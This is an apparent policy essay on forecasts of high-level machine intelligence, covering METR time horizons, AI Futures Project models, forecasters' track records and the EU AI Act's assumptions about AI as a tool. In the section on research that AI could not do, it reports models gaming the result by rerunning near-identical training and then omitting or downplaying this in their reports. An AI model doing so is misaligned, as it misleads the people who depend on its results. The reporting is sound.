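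The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger contractors, a possibility that remains untested.

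A doubling may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Between 2023 and early 2025, AI models passed through the easier range, which may have made their progress look faster than it was.

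METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

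### Extending the trend

Suppose the 50% horizon was 12 hours in February 2026. To reach 2,000 hours, about one working year, it would have to become 167 times as long, which takes 7.4 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 22 months | Late 2027 |
| 131 days | 32 months | Autumn 2028 |
| 196 days | 48 months | Early 2030 |

An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon was seven hours, the date is only two to five months later. Requiring 80% reliability adds 3.3 doublings, or 10 to 21 months.

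All three dates assume that growth stays exponential. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, a method that trains an AI by rewarding successful attempts, and the increase must slow once this spending takes up a large share of their computing budget. METR has so far seen no evidence that growth in the horizon is slowing.

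### From benchmark tasks to ordinary work

Even a one-year horizon would not mean that AI could do any job for a year. METR's contractors had little background on each task, like a new employee, so a two-hour task may take someone who knows the project much less time. Almost all the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR looked at other fields, it found similar exponential growth from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

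This could delay HLMI considerably, since HLMI requires machines to do every task. If the horizon for some kind of work is a thousandth of the horizon for software, it is ten doublings behind. At 131 days per doubling, that is a lag of more than three and a half years, or longer if that field progresses more slowly.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because each has clear instructions and a program to mark the result. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. This is consistent with Hong's finding that no model met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

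Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's scale with records of AI performance on real tasks inside two AI companies. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolations on METR's scale gave task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Much of that gap may come from the units, because Naam notes that an expert in a particular field could be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. Allowing for this would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four, or about two doublings. Naam's more serious finding, though based on only four months at one company, is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. If the slower growth continues, adding a fixed delay to the forecasts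 would not be enough.

### The Automated Coder calculation

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizon to forecast the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather give up its human engineers than its AI. In August 2026 they switched to a different method, partly because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

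The new method uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. In its simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Subtracting one leaves only the AI's contribution, since an uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference. The time to an Automated Coder is then:

months = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2x, a requirement of 20x and a doubling time of five months. The AI's contribution must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes log2(19), or about 4.25 doublings, which is 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives the spring of 2028. Other inputs give other dates:

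| Uplift now | Uplift needed | Doubling time | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | 15 | Late 2027 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 25 | Autumn 2028 |
| 4x | 20x | 5 months | 13 | Autumn 2027 |
| 1.04x | 20x | 5 months | 44 | Spring 2030 |

Raising the uplift needed to 32x, the median in the project's full model, adds less than four months to the forecast. The current uplift matters far more if it is close to 1x, because getting from 1.04x to 2x takes 4.6 doublings, more than getting from 2x to 20x. Even so, the latest date in the table is less than four years away if the doubling continues.

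The 1.04x is the low end of METR's estimate of 1.04x to 1.2x from a study of developers. METR thought the result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound. The 4x is the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's own staff.

Anthropic's surveys also supply much of the evidence for the doubling time. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Adjusting for Claude Mythos Preview being ahead of Anthropic's usual trend lengthens this to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought progress was slower. The two surveys are not very comparable, since the earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a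 geometric mean.

If employees always exaggerate AI's contribution by the same proportion, the doubling time is still correct and only the starting point is wrong. By choosing 2x instead of 4x, Kokotajlo already assumes that the true contribution is a third of what employees report. The method fails more seriously if the exaggeration increases over time, for instance because enthusiasm inside the company is growing.

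A reader of the August update objected that a large speed-up does not show that AI can work without engineers. If people still did a small but essential part of the work, uplift could reach 20x and output would still stop when they left. In the full model, AI can take over a growing share of coding tasks until it can do all of them. The authors consider it unrealistic that people would remain better at some important coding tasks forever. Their view is plausible, but it is an assumption that uplift data cannot confirm.

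### Reported and measured speed-up

In November, METR published evidence from inside Anthropic on both how productive employees say AI makes them and how fast the company's AI is improving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

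Both figures could be correct. Suppose employees' work takes half the time needed to produce a better AI, and running experiments on computers takes the other half. If AI makes the employees 12 times faster but doesn't speed up the experiments, the whole process becomes only about 1.8 times faster.

The calculated date for the Automated Coder depends heavily on the uplift figure used. With an uplift of 12x in November 2026 and Kokotajlo's other inputs, the Automated Coder takes four months to arrive. With 2x, which is close to the measured 1.9x, it takes 21 months. Neither figure is quite the right input, because the 12x is an impression that covers all kinds of work and the 1.9x measures the progress of a whole company. The calculation requires a measurement of how much faster engineers at a leading company now write software.

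It is also unclear how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR's best guess is about 80%, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

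The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The case for a lasting change of pace depends on models that Anthropic has not released.

### Time horizon and revenue

The AI Futures Project still uses two methods besides uplift. One is to choose the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need and estimate when AI will reach it. The estimate depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon comes faster than the last. At a constant four months per doubling, the February 2026 horizon of 71 minutes would reach Kokotajlo's requirement of one working year in autumn 2029. His April forecast of mid-2028 therefore relied on the doublings speeding up. When a reader removed the speed-up from the 2025 model,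 it gave a date of 2042.

The remaining method uses the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters extend this relationship to a guess at the leading company's revenue when it first has an Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expect growth to slow and use a current rate of five to seven times a year. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to its customers.

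The three methods gave similar dates, which the project takes as somewhat encouraging. This agreement would be stronger evidence if separate teams had used the methods, but the same people chose the inputs for all three, and all three use the same model of how computing power and research drive progress. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing its inputs.

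### From automated coding to top experts

An AI that can write any program may still be poor at deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill the project calls research taste. In the full model, automated coding speeds up research, which produces AI with better taste, and that speeds up research further. This eventually leads to TED-AI, which matches top human experts. In August the authors updated the model to include the time needed to retrain AI systems with each improvement, which made the fastest outcomes less likely.

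No company has yet automated coding, so this stage has no measured trend to extend. The authors use their judgement to adjust the results in different directions. Lifland shortens the interval because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. Brendan Halstead, a third author, sets a six-month minimum in a quarter of the simulations to allow for unforeseen delays.

The evidence on research taste is mixed. In an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. But Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

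### How the dates have moved

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates coding around the start of 2027 and then automates AI research. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing it. Lifland's median was 2030 for a milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder.

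| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

Press reports that Kokotajlo has moved his forecast to 2034 describe a version of the model that the project has since replaced. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why the dates then moved earlier. New models had kept up the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut the time horizon's estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The first change is based on a measurement, but the second is a judgement about what the job requires. The medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

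In August, Halstead estimated a 60% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance that it would arrive by January 2035. The model's figures were 70% and nearly 90%, which Halstead thought too confident.

METR's report on Anthropic led to another revision in November, the same month Mother Jones quoted Kokotajlo's warning about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with the project's new forecast, puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and then earlier again within 20 months, which suggests that the uncertainty is larger than any single version of the model indicates.

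Since August, the project's dates have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, a condition that headlines tend to omit. Earlier versions were unclear about this, and the authors discovered that some of them had been assuming the opposite. The forecasts now exclude any delay from regulation or from companies choosing to slow down. Such a delay is a real possibility, since The Indian Express reports that Dario Amodei has called for a voluntary global slowdown with the support of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. A government should therefore read these dates as estimates of how soon the milestones could arrive if neither it nor anyone else slowed development.

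## Evidence that the forecasts are too late or too early

Nobody can score a forecast of HLMI until its date has passed, but many forecasters also predicted what AI would do in 2025 and 2026, and most of those predictions can now be scored. AI has usually improved faster than they expected, most of all in mathematics. But it still tends to fail when researchers give it a whole piece of their own work to do.

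### Eighteen months of forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from early 2025 onwards with events up to October 2026. Todd, who writes about AGI, is on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, so some of the failed forecasts were Todd's own.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
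| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

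Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by more. Todd did better on the time horizon, where the forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 looks about right. Todd may even have overestimated revenue, forecasting $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment by now, though those effects depend on adoption as well as ability.

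Todd attributes the low forecasts to two mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but Todd was unsure whether this would last and often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. The second mistake was to expect benchmark scores to rise by the same number of points each year. A score that rises from 2% to 4% in a year will reach 32% after another three years if it keeps doubling, but only 10% if it gains two points a year. The doubling has to stop as the score nears 100%, but scores on several benchmarks were still very low when people made these forecasts.

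Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies mostly expected too much. Todd thinks their forecasts would have been quite good with a simple correction, such as reading "six months" as six to 18 months. One example is Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that Amodei says this came true at Anthropic but not yet everywhere. Mowshowitz still counts the prediction as wrong.

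Todd's ranking comes from a single period of unusually fast progress. Someone who always expects fast progress will do well in such a period and badly when it ends. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on geopolitical questions, where expecting little change is often right, and that habit may have hurt their forecasts in this period.

People who build tests for AI have made the same kind of error. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would be able to break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

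### Forecasters who expected fast progress

A survey by the AI Digest asked 421 volunteers to predict AI's progress during 2025. They were mostly early in their careers, and nine in ten expected HLMI by 2040. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (1 is expert level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
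| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The volunteers were good at predicting benchmark results and much worse at predicting AI's effects on the world. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. OpenAI also raised its rating of the danger that its models could help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The volunteers had given that change, from medium to high, only a 30% chance.

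On FrontierMath, the volunteers clearly beat the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, expecting a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, predicted in August 2025 that the score would be 32% by the end of 2026. This suggests that following AI closely helps with short-range forecasts, or at least that a group of enthusiasts was right about this period.

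The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in a similar way. In August 2026 it estimated that events had moved at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, in which the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Todd reports that Anthropic was then earning around $65 billion. AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was well behind the scenario, partly because the project had lowered its estimate of the initial contribution. The biggest error was in public attention to AI, which rose much more slowly than in the scenario. The scenario also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign of this.

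Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. If progress continued at 75% of the speed it forecast, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. Kokotajlo uses these figures to check the dates from the project's model.

The grade calls for caution because the project graded its own predictions and left out some that had already come due, such as benchmark scores for mid-2025. More seriously, the graded period ends before AI automates coding in the scenario, which became famous for what happens after that. A forecaster who predicted the same events for 2025 and 2026, followed by a long plateau, would have received the same grade.

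### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest recorded forecasting error concerns mathematics. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI did so in less than two years, with Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

Almost nobody else predicted the Riemann proof. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, predicted it in July 2025, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In September 2026, OpenAI had already announced a solution to another Millennium Prize problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000, as Mowshowitz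 notes in *AI #196*.

This is strong evidence against one reason for expecting AI to stall. Todd had thought AI might do well on problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, but struggle with problems that need a new idea. In mathematics, that gap closed within months.

The survey's error about mathematics is weaker evidence about HLMI. The researchers expected HLMI in 18 years. If they had overestimated every waiting time by the same ratio, it would have taken a little over one year and arrived in early 2026. It did not, so they were far too pessimistic about mathematics in particular.

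The mathematics broadcaster Grant Sanderson made a better forecast, which he and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, discuss in *Grant Sanderson*. Three years earlier, Patel had asked him whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad wouldn't simply be AGI. Sanderson answered that the medal would be another benchmark, like the ones AI had already passed. Patel concedes that Sanderson was right. In the same conversation, Patel asked whether people would still be doing many jobs that AI could not automate by the time it had solved a Millennium Prize problem, and as of December 2026 the answer is yes.

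### Research that AI could not do

The fastest forecasts depend partly on AI being able to invent better ways to train AI, and Epoch AI has tested this skill. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) chose a method from a recent paper by human researchers that trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper, 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips to invent a method that would improve on a strong existing one. They then compared the gain with the gain in the human paper.

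Neither model's method came close to the gain from the human method. Sol's achieved 35% of that gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% after the researchers accounted for the slowdown and excluded improvements that broke the rules. Sol also seemed to have taken its ideas from earlier work. Fable 5's method brought no useful improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs so that luck would eventually produce a good score. They acknowledged in their working notes that this would inflate the result. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A company that used such a system for research would need people to check all the system's output, which would remove much of the benefit.

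The paper was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method without acknowledging it, but still fell short. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several bad results. The models therefore struggled to carry out the idea even when they had it. However, the test used only one human invention, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on it than models would have done a year earlier.

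In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. The sample is very small, but like Owen and Bye's result, it suggests that AI can already do much of the labour of research but is less reliable at producing something an expert would accept.

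Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work cover more ordinary tasks, such as designing a chart or planning a study. Hong and colleagues explain that even the best score in the October round, 65%, counts as failure on every task, because a person's work with the same faults would have gone back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models. The conclusion itself was wrong, so an editor could not have fixed it by correcting a sentence or two.

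In November, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, so asking a model to check its own output may not help much.

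These results support a later date only if progress on such tasks is slow, and the limited evidence suggests it is not. If the October and November rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month. Epoch AI had already dropped one charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and its staff now partly automate that job. Anson Ho, a researcher there, first tried to hand over his own tasks to AI in February. It failed all of them, but he did not expect it to keep failing all of them until the end of the decade.

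### Reasons to expect a longer wait

AI's abilities are very uneven, and HLMI requires it to be good at everything. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often agents at the company completed research tasks on their own. From March to October, their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46%. But in October the rate was 79% for monitoring a training run and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The average is also well below what METR's chart might suggest, since a model released in February could complete about half of METR's 12-hour tasks.

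Models' abilities do not always become more even as the models improve. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wants. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* is more positive about Fable 5.2, a rival model. From a single request, Fable 5.2 worked out how to control an unfamiliar keyboard with no public instructions and wrote six games for it. The newsletter calls the model "almost" AGI, using a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer, but still finds important gaps in its ability at those tasks.

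Physical work is further behind. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports a November test in which nine leading models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. All of them could steer it around a warehouse, and the best could play a toy piano. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes. The main difficulty was grasping. Part of this gap may close without better AI. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, improved control software raised the success rate at standing bottles upright from five in ten to ten in ten with the same model. Still, a forecaster who expects HLMI by 2030 has to believe that robots will go from failing to load a washing machine to outperforming surgeons and electricians in about three years.

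Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, which is hard for a legal strategy or a plan for a new product. Patel and Sanderson discuss how even new mathematical concepts may take a century to prove their worth. In Mowshowitz's account of the Patel interview, Amodei gives a 90% chance that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses" within ten years, and says the need for verification is one thing that could prevent this. But he argues that models trained on checkable tasks also improve at others. Mowshowitz mostly agrees, but adds that they improve less at those.

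Low scores on harder tests only weakly support this explanation. The research firm SemiAnalysis released a benchmark of valuable work in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, on which the best model scored 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). But benchmark designers deliberately pick tasks that today's models fail, and FrontierMath scores were also very low at first.

Progress might also slow because companies run short of computing power or data. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of office and other knowledge jobs by 2034, and a 75% chance by 2045. He expects the world's supply of computing power to become a constraint around 2028. How much that slows progress depends on whether researchers can keep finding more efficient methods without ever larger experiments. Kokotajlo thinks they largely can,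 but Alexander finds his argument hard to follow and leans towards Lifland's later dates. Data might be a constraint because there are many more examples of average work than of outstanding work, so it might be harder for AI to surpass the best people than to match average ones.

Today's methods may also lack something essential. Current models mostly stop learning once training ends, and rely on written notes to remember what happened on a job. An employee with that limitation might be brilliant on the first day and no better after a year. Patel has long pressed this objection, while Amodei thinks it probably will not matter. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes goes further, arguing in Shapira's interview *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"* that the next generation of AI will work on different principles, closer to those of the human brain.

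If high-level machine intelligence needs a breakthrough, its arrival date is less certain but not necessarily late. Byrnes, for example, sees the change as already on the horizon. Nobody has a trend line for breakthroughs, so someone who believes one is necessary should put less weight on METR's chart and give some chance to both very early and very late dates.

### Kokotajlo, Erdil and Patel

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel's podcast published on 27 November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance that AI would be better than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%. The researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20%, and gave 2040 as his median for full automation.

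In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo expected that AI would be able to do 99% of remote jobs within four years, and Erdil expected it to take 40. A participant in a later discussion judged that Kokotajlo had predicted somewhat too much progress for 2024, but that AI was advancing substantially faster than in Erdil's scenario.

Erdil's main argument for late dates was that acting as an agent, by pursuing a goal through a long and changing situation, is much harder than specialised skills such as mathematics. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that this led Erdil to expect transformative AI in 30 to 35 years or more, while a colleague, Matthew Barnett, expected it in 10 to 15. The AI of late 2026 can prove theorems but mismanages a pilot study, which looks rather like what Erdil's argument would predict. But agents have improved faster than a 30-year wait would suggest,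 as OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks show.

Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts have clearly moved much closer together, mostly because Erdil's has moved earlier, though their milestones differ too much for exact comparison. In 2023 Erdil's median for remote jobs was in the early 2060s. It is now 2040 for full automation, which sounds like a harder target. Kokotajlo's forecast of 2027 has moved later by perhaps a year or two.

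Both now treat very early arrival as a serious possibility. The safety researcher Paul Christiano's estimate is similar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down.

Patel also changed position. Limitless Podcast reports that Patel gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 in an earlier interview, and at the start of 2026 still thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel's essay of 13 November, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, gave a much earlier forecast. Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* reports that Patel now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within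 months. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes the essay's forecast that AI will be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

The change probably came before the essay. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) reports that in mid-October Patel was already saying, in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, that AI would match people at every kind of thinking within a couple of years. Patel also mentioned someone at Anthropic who expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months, based on inside information that the person would not describe. Outsiders can't check that information, so they can do little more than note that people inside the companies believe the claim.

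Patel's main public reason was AI's speed in mathematics. This deserves some weight, because Patel had been a well-informed sceptic with specific objections. But success is easiest to check in mathematics, so one would expect AI to advance quickly there even if the sceptics were right about everything else. AI research is only partly like mathematics. A computer can measure whether a new training method works, but each trial is expensive, and Owen and Bye's models had trouble choosing which trials to run.

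### From next year's benchmark to HLMI

A correct forecast supports a view only if rival views made the result less likely. For example, a minister might think HLMI is equally likely to arrive around 2032 or around 2060, and then see a high benchmark score. If people on both sides had given that result a 60% chance, the minister has learned nothing about when HLMI will arrive. If those who expect 2032 had given it 60% and those who expect 2060 only 20%, the odds become three to one, and the minister should put 75% on the earlier date.

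For 2025 the evidence looks more like the first case. Epoch AI compared the AI Digest volunteers who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group had forecast higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate, with the second slightly ahead. Epoch AI points out that Lifland and Erdil differ over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards HLMI, so they could agree on next year's scores and still be decades apart on when HLMI will arrive.

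Forecasters who underestimate AI's progress more do not always expect AGI later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, superforecasters underestimated progress more than experts did, yet in the spring of 2026 they gave a slightly earlier median year for AGI.

The results from 2026 are more informative, because many people who expected slow progress had thought them very unlikely. They justify earlier forecasts for anything that resembles mathematics, programming or hacking. However, the same models, with the same growth in computing power behind them, produced nearly all the high scores, so the results should not count as a dozen separate confirmations. If that growth slowed, most of the trends would slow together.

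An early success brings HLMI forward only to the extent that it speeds up the slowest tasks. Suppose HLMI needs three more abilities, which would otherwise arrive in 2030, 2035 and 2045. If the first arrives in 2027 instead, HLMI still comes in 2045. But if that first ability is AI research, it could bring the other two forward, perhaps by many years. Kokotajlo's forecast depends on this happening quickly. The past 18 months provide almost no direct evidence on whether it will, but Owen and Bye plan to run further rounds of their test, which could supply some well before 2029.

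The track record is therefore most useful for judging forecasts that cover a similar length of time. Kokotajlo and Erdil were giving odds on the next two years, and an 18-month record of underestimating AI is a fair reason to take the higher odds seriously. It is much weaker evidence on whether robots will be better than plumbers in 2035 or 2055. Erdil's 20% may be the most informative number for the first premise of the argument for early action, because he has argued for late dates since at least 2023. Better-than-expert AI need not be HLMI, but laws written now would still have to cope with it.

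## What it means for a policy to treat AI as a tool

For policy purposes, a tool is something whose purpose people set and whose effects depend on a person's decision. A hammer is a tool in this sense, and so is a program that scores loan applications for a bank clerk, who then decides whether to lend. A law treats AI as a tool, even if it never uses the word, if its rules would stop working properly once AI began to choose its own aims or act without a person's decision.

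The European Union's AI Act is a good law to examine here because it covers AI in general and lawmakers modelled it on the rules for ordinary products.

### A law built on product safety

The Act, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), regulates AI much as the EU regulates toys, lifts and building materials. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, explain that a product's purpose determines which safety requirements apply to it. A company that makes geotextiles, the synthetic fabrics that reinforce or drain soil, must follow one standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams. Purpose also determines whether a product is good enough. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony that was two centimetres taller than advertised, because the buyer wanted it for competitions it was too tall to enter.

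The Act sorts AI systems into tiers, mostly by use. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. For some other systems, it requires only that people be told they are dealing with AI, and it places almost no requirements on most systems.

A system can be high-risk because it is a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device, or is a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use on a list that covers eight areas, including hiring, education and asylum.

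Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most uses on the list, the provider can do the assessment itself. These rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### The six tool assumptions

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act tacitly relies on being able to draw a boundary around a system at release, on its risks staying fairly stable, and on clear roles that show who is responsible. The Act's definitions and exclusions suggest a longer list of six assumptions:

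1. *A fixed purpose.* In the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, "intended purpose" means the use that the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Even "performance" means the system's ability to achieve that purpose. If a company sells a program to rank applicants for shop jobs, an inspector knows what to test.

2. *A human between output and effect.* Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. For example, a benefits officer who sees a recommendation to refuse a claim can still grant it.

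3. *Stable behaviour after release.* A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. If nobody makes such a change, the old assessment stands. A hospital that buys an approved scanner program can therefore expect it to work next year as it does today.

4. *Identifiable responsible people.* The provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses it for work. If a retailer buys the program for ranking applicants and reconfigures it to judge its own staff for promotion, the retailer probably becomes the provider of the altered system and takes on the provider's duties.

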